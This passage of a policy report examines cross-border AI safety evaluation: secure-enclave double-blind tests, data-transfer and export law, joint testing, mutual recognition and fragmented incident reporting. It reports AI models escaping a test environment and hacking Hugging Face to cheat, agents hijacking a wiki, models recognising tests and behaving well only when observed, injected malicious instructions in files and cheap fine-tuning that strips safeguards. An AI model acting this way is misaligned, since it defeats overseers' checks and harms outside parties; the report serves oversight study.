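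Both sides have to trust the chip manufacturers to protect the secret numbers and assume that no manufacturer will collude with the cloud company. They also depend on the hardware having no serious flaws, and researchers have found several in earlier enclaves. Outside reviews may not cover the hardware. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days examining Private AI Compute, a Google service that relies on similar protections, but its review excluded the underlying AMD-based platform.

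### The enclave trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a small pilot in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used public stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2, an old open model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced AISI's confidential questions. The pilot's secure enclave used an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

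With everyone on one call, the partners took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the test and run it. Moving data and computing took only 71 seconds of that time. The pilot showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but neither risked exposing a real secret, and the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model that involved real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, supplied prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts about harmful content in the country. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for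 first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

The technical report gives no safety scores for Gemini, so the trial is evidence only about the method. It also acknowledges some gaps. Google could not rewrite all of its code with public components in time, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the software to check its fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what was running, and the enclave was in Google's cloud. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google for assurance that Google could not read the prompts. Using an independent cloud company would reduce this reliance, but Google would then have to put its weights on another company's machines.

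A larger model would be harder to test this way. The 2026 trial used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 such chips just to hold the weights. The enclave would also have to protect the connections between the chips, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing time. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

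### A French test of a model in Texas

Suppose a French health authority has 1,000 real prompts from hospital doctors and wants to know whether the Texas model gives dangerous advice. It needs a lawful ground to use the prompts, including an exception for health data, and may still need this even if it removes the patients' names. The authority and the developer then have to decide where to put the enclave, since either the prompts or the weights must travel.

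| What moves | Enclave in France | Enclave in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Stay in France. No transfer if nobody outside Europe has access | Leave France encrypted. Probably a transfer, which needs a legal basis |
| Weights | Leave the United States encrypted. US export rules may require a licence | Stay in the United States |
| Answers | Go only to the French authority | Return to France encrypted, for the authority alone |
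| Scores | May go to the developer if they identify no patient | The same |

European law is unclear about prompts sent to an enclave in Texas. The EDPB's advice distinguishes encrypted backups from data that a cloud company needs to read. An enclave fits neither description, because the chip processes readable prompts that the company cannot see. A regulator might accept this as a sufficient safeguard, but the authority would still need a basis for the transfer. If the cloud company takes part in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the adequacy decision provides one while it remains in force.

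An enclave in France avoids that question but raises one about export controls. US regulations exempt some transfers of encrypted technology, but the exemption may not apply here because the chip has to decrypt the model to run it. After the June 2026 order, a cautious developer would ask the Commerce Department first.

Blocking laws matter when another government wants the evidence. If US prosecutors ordered an American cloud company to produce prompts from the enclave in France, Article 48 of the GDPR would apply, but the company would have nothing readable to hand over. After the enclave shut down, the key would be gone too. If the developer were Chinese, complying with the French request could require official approval under China's Data Security Law, whether or not the data was encrypted.

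The scores are the easiest results to send across the border. A finding that the model missed a dangerous drug interaction in 31 of 1,000 cases identifies nobody, though a breakdown by rare disease might. The developer will probably want examples to help it fix the fault, and the authority could invent cases that cause the same mistake.

### Summary reports and joint tests

Most governments will never test a frontier model themselves and will have to rely on someone else's report. The tester runs the evaluation, removes personal data and sensitive questions, and shares its methods and scores. Readers cannot check the findings against the raw answers and have to trust both the tester and the developer that gave it access. AISI's report on Mythos Preview served this purpose for much of the world. CEPA notes that governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified US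 assessments.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members that run joint tests: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. After exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, the network published a third in July 2025, on AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not list the US among the participants.

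One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore gave 158 tasks, half on each risk, to a large closed model and a smaller open-weight model, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, while others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people in the participating countries checked the grades. The UK led the other half, which covered cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

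The organisers wanted to improve their methods rather than rank models, and they identified the models only by letter. They used mostly public tasks and simulated tools for the fraud and leakage tests, so they did not have to exchange real people's data. The exercise is good evidence that institutes can agree on a common procedure, but it does not show that they would share secret tests or that developers would let them all examine an unreleased model.

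In a separate test with South Korea, Singapore AISI gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. The agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data. An inspector who received only a summary of completed tasks would have missed those failures.

### When one authority can accept another's test

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's test instead of repeating it. For this to be reasonable, the tester should share at least:

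- the exact model version and the safeguards it switched off
- the prompts and tools it used, or a sample if the questions are secret
- the number of attempts at each task
- the grading rules, including how it counted refusals
- any access the developer refused, and any tests it could not finish
- who paid for the work and who could change the report

The number of attempts matters because small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. For example, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The version matters because results go out of date, as AISI's did within a month.

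The network has started to agree on common methods. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, tells evaluators to grade all models by the same criteria but lets them adapt the prompts to bring out each model's best performance. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, most questions specific to agents, or how to interpret results. Those omissions would matter for models such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the disputes about them concerned safeguards and the ability to carry out long attacks.

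A state that recognises another state's evaluation cannot check it. France could read a thorough British report without knowing whether the developer had given AISI the right model or whether AISI had left out an awkward result. The evaluating government may also have its own interests. NIST (2026), the US agency that houses CAISI, writes that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. That statement concerns evaluation methods rather than altering results, but another government could reasonably ask for more than CAISI's word.

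France could check some things for itself by asking AISI to add secret French prompts, sending an observer, or repeating a random sample of the tasks remotely. The two institutes could also test the same open model separately and compare their scores. If the scores agreed, France would have some reason to trust AISI's methods on a closed model, but no added reason to believe the developer was honest.

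These checks suit allies better than rivals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider agreements under which states would verify that others evaluate the risks of powerful models before releasing them widely. A state that wanted to cheat could interfere with the evidence as well as the report. *Beyond Training* rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

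### What open weights reveal

If a developer publishes a model's weights, any state with enough chips and skilled staff can test the model within its own borders, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, without showing anyone its prompts. The state can also study the model's internal workings, retrain it to remove the safeguards, or repeat another institute's test exactly. Recognizing another institute's results then becomes much easier, because a government that doubts them can rerun the test.

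Inspectors who download a published model still cannot see the developer's training and test records, so they cannot tell what its staff warned about or whether it found a danger and published the model anyway. The developer's online service may have extra filters or run a newer version, so a test of the downloaded model may not describe what customers use. The developer may also decide not to publish its next model, and a foreign inspector would then have to ask for access.

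## Whether fragmented rules hinder or help safety oversight

Foreign inspectors ask for access under different laws, and they don't always share what they find. Some experts think this division weakens oversight, while others would rather have several authorities than one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for both views but doesn't recommend either course. According to the report, countries without strong coordination find it harder to deal with harms that cross borders, companies that relocate to avoid strict rules, gaps in governments' expertise and incompatible national standards. But coordination also limits sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can require long negotiations.

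### Rules, data and infrastructure

"Fragmentation" can mean that rules, data or infrastructure are divided between jurisdictions, and an argument about one kind may not apply to the others.

When rules are fragmented, countries require different things of the same company. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows this for incident reporting deadlines. The EU AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk AI system two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California normally gives frontier developers 15 days. Schwab and colleagues found Indian cybersecurity guidelines that allow only six hours.

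Data is fragmented when separate authorities or companies hold parts of the evidence and nobody combines those parts. Infrastructure is fragmented when countries rely on separate data centres, cloud services or models.

One kind of fragmentation can occur without the others. New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the two states' rules are similar, but each state has its own reporting duty. In Southeast Asia, the rules differ but data still moves between countries. Denise Wong, a deputy commissioner at Singapore's data protection authority, said that countries there respect one another's systems (LaCasse, *Global push for 'digital sovereignty' risks complicating global data flows, innovation*). If every country passed the same strict localisation law, the rules would be identical but the data would be completely divided.

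### Split incident evidence

The most common complaint about fragmentation is that no authority sees enough incidents to recognise a pattern. Suppose that one fault in a model causes nine incidents, three each in France, India and Brazil, and that each country's authority raises an alarm after five related incidents. None of them would raise an alarm, but a single body with the same threshold that received all the reports would have done so after the fifth. If the incidents continued to divide evenly, the fault could cause 12 before any national authority reached five.

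The illustration assumes that authorities count related incidents together, which the main laws on frontier models do not require. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both assess incidents one at a time. In their example, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at its peak. A single image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, while the whole series would score four or five. EU rules for the financial sector, by contrast, require companies to combine IT incidents that have the same root cause.

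A single world authority that applied the AI Act or SB 53 could therefore miss the nine incidents too. Merging the reports would help only if someone also had the job of looking for connections. Schwab and colleagues found no body with that job in any of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, and ten of them had no reporting duty of their own. Even within the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, while reports on the most capable general-purpose models go to the AI Office. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish these reports.

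Companies can also hold separate parts of the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environment of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. OpenAI then disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office.

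Lawyers disagree about whether the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident had to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) points to the Act's exemption for testing before release. LawAI, a research institute, found it far from clear whether the breach met the definitions in California, New York and Illinois law.

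In this case the fragmented rules did little harm, because OpenAI published the main facts. Two of its employees reconstructed the incident in a 40-minute talk at a security conference in August. Any regulator could also read about it in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, attacks on their models and dangerous new capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement but says details of its use are unclear.

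These channels contain only what somebody has noticed and decided to disclose. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over the wiki, which neither the company nor the AI Office had noticed. Collecting every company's automated alerts in one place would still leave gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

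Google's head of privacy policy, Lanah Kammourieh Donnelly, makes a similar argument about cyberattacks. At the conference that LaCasse covered, she said that attackers work across borders, while strict sovereignty rules would confine defenders to working within their own countries. Google benefits commercially from free data flows, but her point about security does not depend on that. A bank in Brazil can prepare for an attack more easily if a bank in France can send it the attacker's methods and addresses.

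### Whether data rules have blocked an evaluation or a report

There appears to be no documented case in which a localisation law or transfer restriction stopped or delayed a safety evaluation of an AI model, or kept an authority or company from sharing an AI incident report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that these laws can create legal barriers for foreign auditors who want remote access to a country's AI systems. It cites China's Cybersecurity Law as an example but does not name an audit that the law prevented.

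The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the rules are harmless. An institute may never propose a test that its lawyers expect to be illegal, and neither a developer nor a government has much reason to publicise a delay. But public accounts of the 2026 disputes over access to Mythos and Fable describe other obstacles, mainly company consent, security and US export controls.

Confidentiality rules limit the sharing of incident evidence more clearly than data sovereignty rules do. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports on a developer's internal use of its models to staff with a specific need to know, according to the text on Counsel Stack. This restriction would apply even if every record stayed in California. Companies may also withhold information to protect trade secrets, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) links this concern to under-reporting.

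The closest precedent for a privacy rule interrupting safety reports comes from outside AI oversight. Messaging companies scan for images of child sexual abuse and report what they find, including to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, and in late 2020 companies were unsure whether they could still scan them. Reports to the National Center from accounts in the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *EU Failure on Child Safety*. The foundation campaigns for a permanent law allowing scanning, so it has an interest in stressing the fall.

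The EU then passed a temporary exemption. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, and it lapsed from 3 April to 31 July. This time Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants*. The effect of the same legal gap can therefore vary with how much risk companies will accept.

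The rule in that dispute concerned the confidentiality of messages and did not require anyone to keep data in Europe. It is still a useful warning for AI, because a provider that is not allowed to read its users' prompts cannot report what they contain. A localisation law is less likely to have this effect, since reviewers inside the country can still read the logs and send a description abroad without names.

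Aviation offers a model for such descriptions. EU law requires airlines and their staff to report certain safety events and lets them report other events voluntarily. It protects them with rules on removing identities and avoiding punishment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes a similar approach for AI, but notes that detailed categories, though useful to investigators, can identify people when a combination is rare. For example, the French hospital could report that a model had recommended a dangerous dose. If it added the patient's age, town and rare disease, a reader might work out who the patient was.

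### Moving to lenient countries

Bengio and colleagues list relocation among the problems that coordination could reduce, though their passage on it names no company that has moved. Relocation weakens oversight only if strict rules burden a developer enough to matter, the developer can move the activity the rules cover, and the move frees the developer from those rules.

Whether strict rules drive AI companies away is hard to judge from experience so far. OpenAI and Anthropic still had their headquarters in California almost a year after SB 53 took effect. But that law mostly requires documents and reports, and its penalties are small for such companies. Their decision to stay is weak evidence of how they would respond to a law that made them delay or change a model.

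Moving to another country is also difficult, because few countries have enough chips and electricity for frontier training. Chinese developers that rent chips in Malaysia went there for computing power rather than to avoid safety inspections.

A developer that moved from France to Texas would still be subject to the EU AI Act if it sold its model in Europe. It would escape only the duties that depend on where it works. Relocation therefore threatens rules on internal use more than rules on sales, since a company can develop and use a model in a lenient country without ever selling it.

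Companies can also take the less drastic step of keeping their offices where they are and releasing a model later in countries with strict rules. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) describes research that found this happens in Europe. European users wait longer for new models, but regulators can learn from problems that appear elsewhere first.

Governments may weaken their rules before any company leaves. Bengio and colleagues observe that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI industry and adopting safety measures that slow it, particularly if they think rivals are not adopting similar measures. A common minimum standard would reduce the pressure to weaken rules only if each country believed its rivals were following it.

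### Repeating the same tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that few people are qualified to test frontier models, and Schwab and colleagues cite evaluators who say their access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. If three countries each use those days to ask the same questions about biological weapons, nobody may have time to examine how the model behaves in long tasks.

Some repetition is useful, however. If three institutes each ran the simulated attack with Mythos Preview and got the same result as AISI, 3 successes in 10 attempts, the combined 9 successes in 30 would narrow the range for the true success rate from 7–65% to roughly 15–49%. A second institute might also find a mistake in how the first set up the test.

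In most countries, the problem is a lack of independent testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in the 20 jurisdictions they studied, but only six were in binding law. Ninety allowed or required self-assessment, while 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Most of the instruments also did not specify a passing score for models. If governments adopted such rules, each of the 20 jurisdictions could require its own paperwork without any independent test taking place.

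Institutes can save time by dividing subjects among themselves, as they did in their 2025 joint exercise. But each would then depend on an institute abroad for the subjects it had not tested.

### National AI programmes and hidden use

Governments increasingly want AI systems that foreign companies cannot withdraw. Bojana Bellamy, who heads a policy centre at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, told the same conference that many more countries now treat control over data and AI as part of industrial policy. Each national programme could create another developer to oversee, perhaps in a country without an experienced safety institute.

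So far, national programmes have produced no frontier developer in the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. Most will probably adapt open-weight models that others have trained, and an overseer can examine the original model once for all of them. Adaptation can remove the model's safeguards, though, so the overseer would still have to check how each programme had changed it.

Gomes also argues that restricting open-weight models can drive people to use AI where nobody can monitor it. If people lose access and have no supervised alternative, Gomes expects more of them to use AI secretly, depend on foreign clouds or turn to providers outside Western regulation. As evidence that controls provoke evasion, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity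 leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

This evidence shows that some people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions make the world less safe overall, because nobody has measured how much dangerous use the restrictions prevented. The Gartner survey also concerned employers' bans on public chatbots, which are very different from a state's limits on model weights. Employees who want help with a report may return to an approved tool if their employer provides one, but a criminal would have little reason to do so.

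The argument is more convincing about data sovereignty rules than about controls on weights, because a strict local-processing rule can push a hospital from a monitored foreign service to an open-weight model it runs itself. Gomes proposes providing monitored alternatives and building checks into the chips that run the models. Monitored alternatives would work only where local data centres and money are available, and the built-in checks would not cover the millions of chips already in use.

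Gomes also doubts that keeping a model closed protects its safeguards. In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it through the company's own service. This took as few as ten harmful examples and cost less than $0.20. Providers can respond to such attacks by checking the training examples or withdrawing the fine-tuning service, but they can't do either once someone has downloaded the weights.

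### Several independent inspectors

The best argument for divided oversight is that inspectors who work separately can catch one another's mistakes. For example, if a model has a dangerous fault and each of three inspectors independently has a 40% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one finds it is about 78% (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). If they all use the same test, they succeed or fail together, and the chance remains 40%.

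Real inspectors would usually fall somewhere in between, even if they wrote different tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Suppose the faulty model recognises any test and behaves well in half of all cases, and each inspector finds the fault 80% of the time in the other half. Each inspector's overall rate is still 40%, but the three together find the fault in only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 50%, of cases. Adding inspectors would barely raise that figure. To find the fault more often, they would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the model had behaved with customers.

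More inspectors also mean more false alarms. If each wrongly flagged a safe model 10% of the time, at least one of the three would do so 27% of the time. Authorities would need a way to settle disagreements without automatically favouring the most lenient finding.

Several inspectors may also be harder for a developer to influence than one. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how outside assessors rely on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. A developer facing three inspectors with separate budgets would have to worry that one would publish what the others left out. This protection is much weaker if the developer can decide who gets access, because it could work with the friendliest institute and ignore the others. No law prevented Anthropic from releasing Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

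Inspectors in different countries may also be less independent of each other than they look. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. A European evaluation and a private American one could therefore share methods, and a blind spot in those methods would affect both.

Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one widely used model can affect hospitals, banks and schools at once. Countries that used different models would be less likely to suffer the same failure at the same time. But separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, so they may share weaknesses. Kammourieh Donnelly argues against localisation because it creates a single point of failure when a company must keep all its data in one country and cannot spread copies across several.

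### Power to stop a local service

Supporters of local hosting value control as well as privacy. Caroline Louveaux, Mastercard's chief privacy officer, said at the conference that the main question is now who controls the data and the systems, rather than whether the data is secure. If a chatbot runs in Frankfurt, German authorities can have the servers switched off without foreign help. Berlin's data protection commissioner could not do that with DeepSeek's servers in China.

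Switching off the servers stops the service only if users cannot reach another copy of the model. A provider could send users' requests to servers in Ireland within seconds, so the authorities would also need an order that bound the company or blocked its traffic. With an open-weight model, the authorities would have to find everyone in the country who was running it.

A government may also hesitate to use the power. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing problems after release is difficult because it disrupts the organisations that rely on a model. If a minister switched off a model that hospitals used to write prescriptions, patients could be harmed immediately, while the danger behind the order might still be uncertain. The power is more useful if the hospitals have a backup system ready.

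Local control can make it harder to withdraw a model worldwide. A developer that runs every copy of its model can disable them all when it discovers a serious fault. But if ten governments have insisted on copies that work without the developer, ten operators have to act, and one may refuse because it distrusts the warning. Such independent copies would have protected Europeans from the June 2026 order on Fable 5, but they could also keep a dangerous model running.

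### Bargaining with access to a market

A state with a large market can require safety measures as a condition of selling there. Data protection is the usual precedent. Dale Sunderland, an Irish data protection commissioner, said at the conference that many countries aligned their laws with the GDPR, though the United States did not. Companies often found it cheaper to use one set of systems for everyone than to maintain a weaker set for customers outside Europe.

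Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether AI rules will spread in the same way. Christoph (2026) argues that they usually will not, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. It can give European customers a full risk assessment and customers elsewhere a short summary. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Since a separate model for each market would be expensive, companies that sign the code would in effect follow it worldwide.

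Both views can be right, but about different duties. A rule that requires better protection of the weights benefits everyone, because a thief could use a stolen model anywhere. A duty to give European officials a test report helps other countries only if the officials share it. Some safeguards, such as a filter on the model's answers, are also easy to vary by market.

The argument also supports having large markets more than having separate ones. The EU has influence because 27 countries adopted a single AI Act and can close their markets together. If each country had written its own law, a developer could have left the smaller ones at little cost. Dividing rules among a few large blocs might preserve this influence, but it would weaken if countries within a bloc wrote their own rules.

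### Learning from different rules

Nobody yet knows which AI safety rules work best, so it may be useful for countries to try different ones. Bengio and colleagues list reduced experimentation as one cost of international coordination. Incident reporting would be a good area to compare. The EU can fine companies that fail to report, whereas India's 2025 guidelines propose a national database to which companies could report without fear of penalties. South Korea's financial regulator has voluntary guidelines that ask companies to report potential serious AI incidents.

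If India received many more reports per user than the EU, it might be because fear of fines discourages reporting in the EU, because India defined incidents more broadly, or because India had more of them. Schwab and colleagues caution against using the number of reports to measure how many serious incidents have occurred. Bans are also hard to compare across jurisdictions. They found four ways of prohibiting loss of control over an AI system, from a general principle in the United Arab Emirates to a required kill switch in New South Wales, with no shared threshold.

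Researchers can learn from different rules without waiting for results from each country. Gomez and colleagues combined ideas from several fields, including the World Health Organization's list of diseases that governments must always report, into an eight-part test for AI incidents. They applied it to ten documented cases, of which five qualified for international action, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. The sample is small and the researchers chose the cases, but applying the test let them find weaknesses in existing laws before a serious incident exposed them.

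Regulatory experiments are less attractive when failure could be catastrophic. A country that tries a weak reporting rule can correct it after a few missed incidents. If a country tries going without rules on the theft of model weights and thieves take a dangerous model, other countries suffer the consequences and nobody can reverse the theft.

### When each argument holds

The arguments concern different kinds of fragmentation, so a reader can accept several at once. For example, three countries could share incident reports while testing models separately.

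| Argument | Kind of fragmentation | Conditions under which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hinders: nobody sees the pattern | Data | Single incidents look minor, authorities do not exchange reports, and somebody would look for connections if they did |
| Hinders: developers move | Rules | Duties depend on where the work happens, and avoiding them saves more than the move costs |
| Hinders: experts repeat tests | Rules and data | Institutes compete for the same staff or days of access, and another result would add little certainty |
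| Hinders: more developers and hidden use | Infrastructure | National programmes reach the frontier, or users lose a monitored service and have only unmonitored ones |
| Helps: independent inspectors | Rules and data | They use different methods, the developer cannot choose among them, and each can publish its findings |
| Helps: a state can stop a service | Infrastructure | Users cannot easily switch to a copy elsewhere, and essential services can manage without the model |
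| Helps: markets give influence | Rules | The market is large, and the required change is costly to confine to it |
| Helps: varied rules show what works | Rules | Authorities measure results in the same way and publish them, and a failed experiment does limited, reversible harm |
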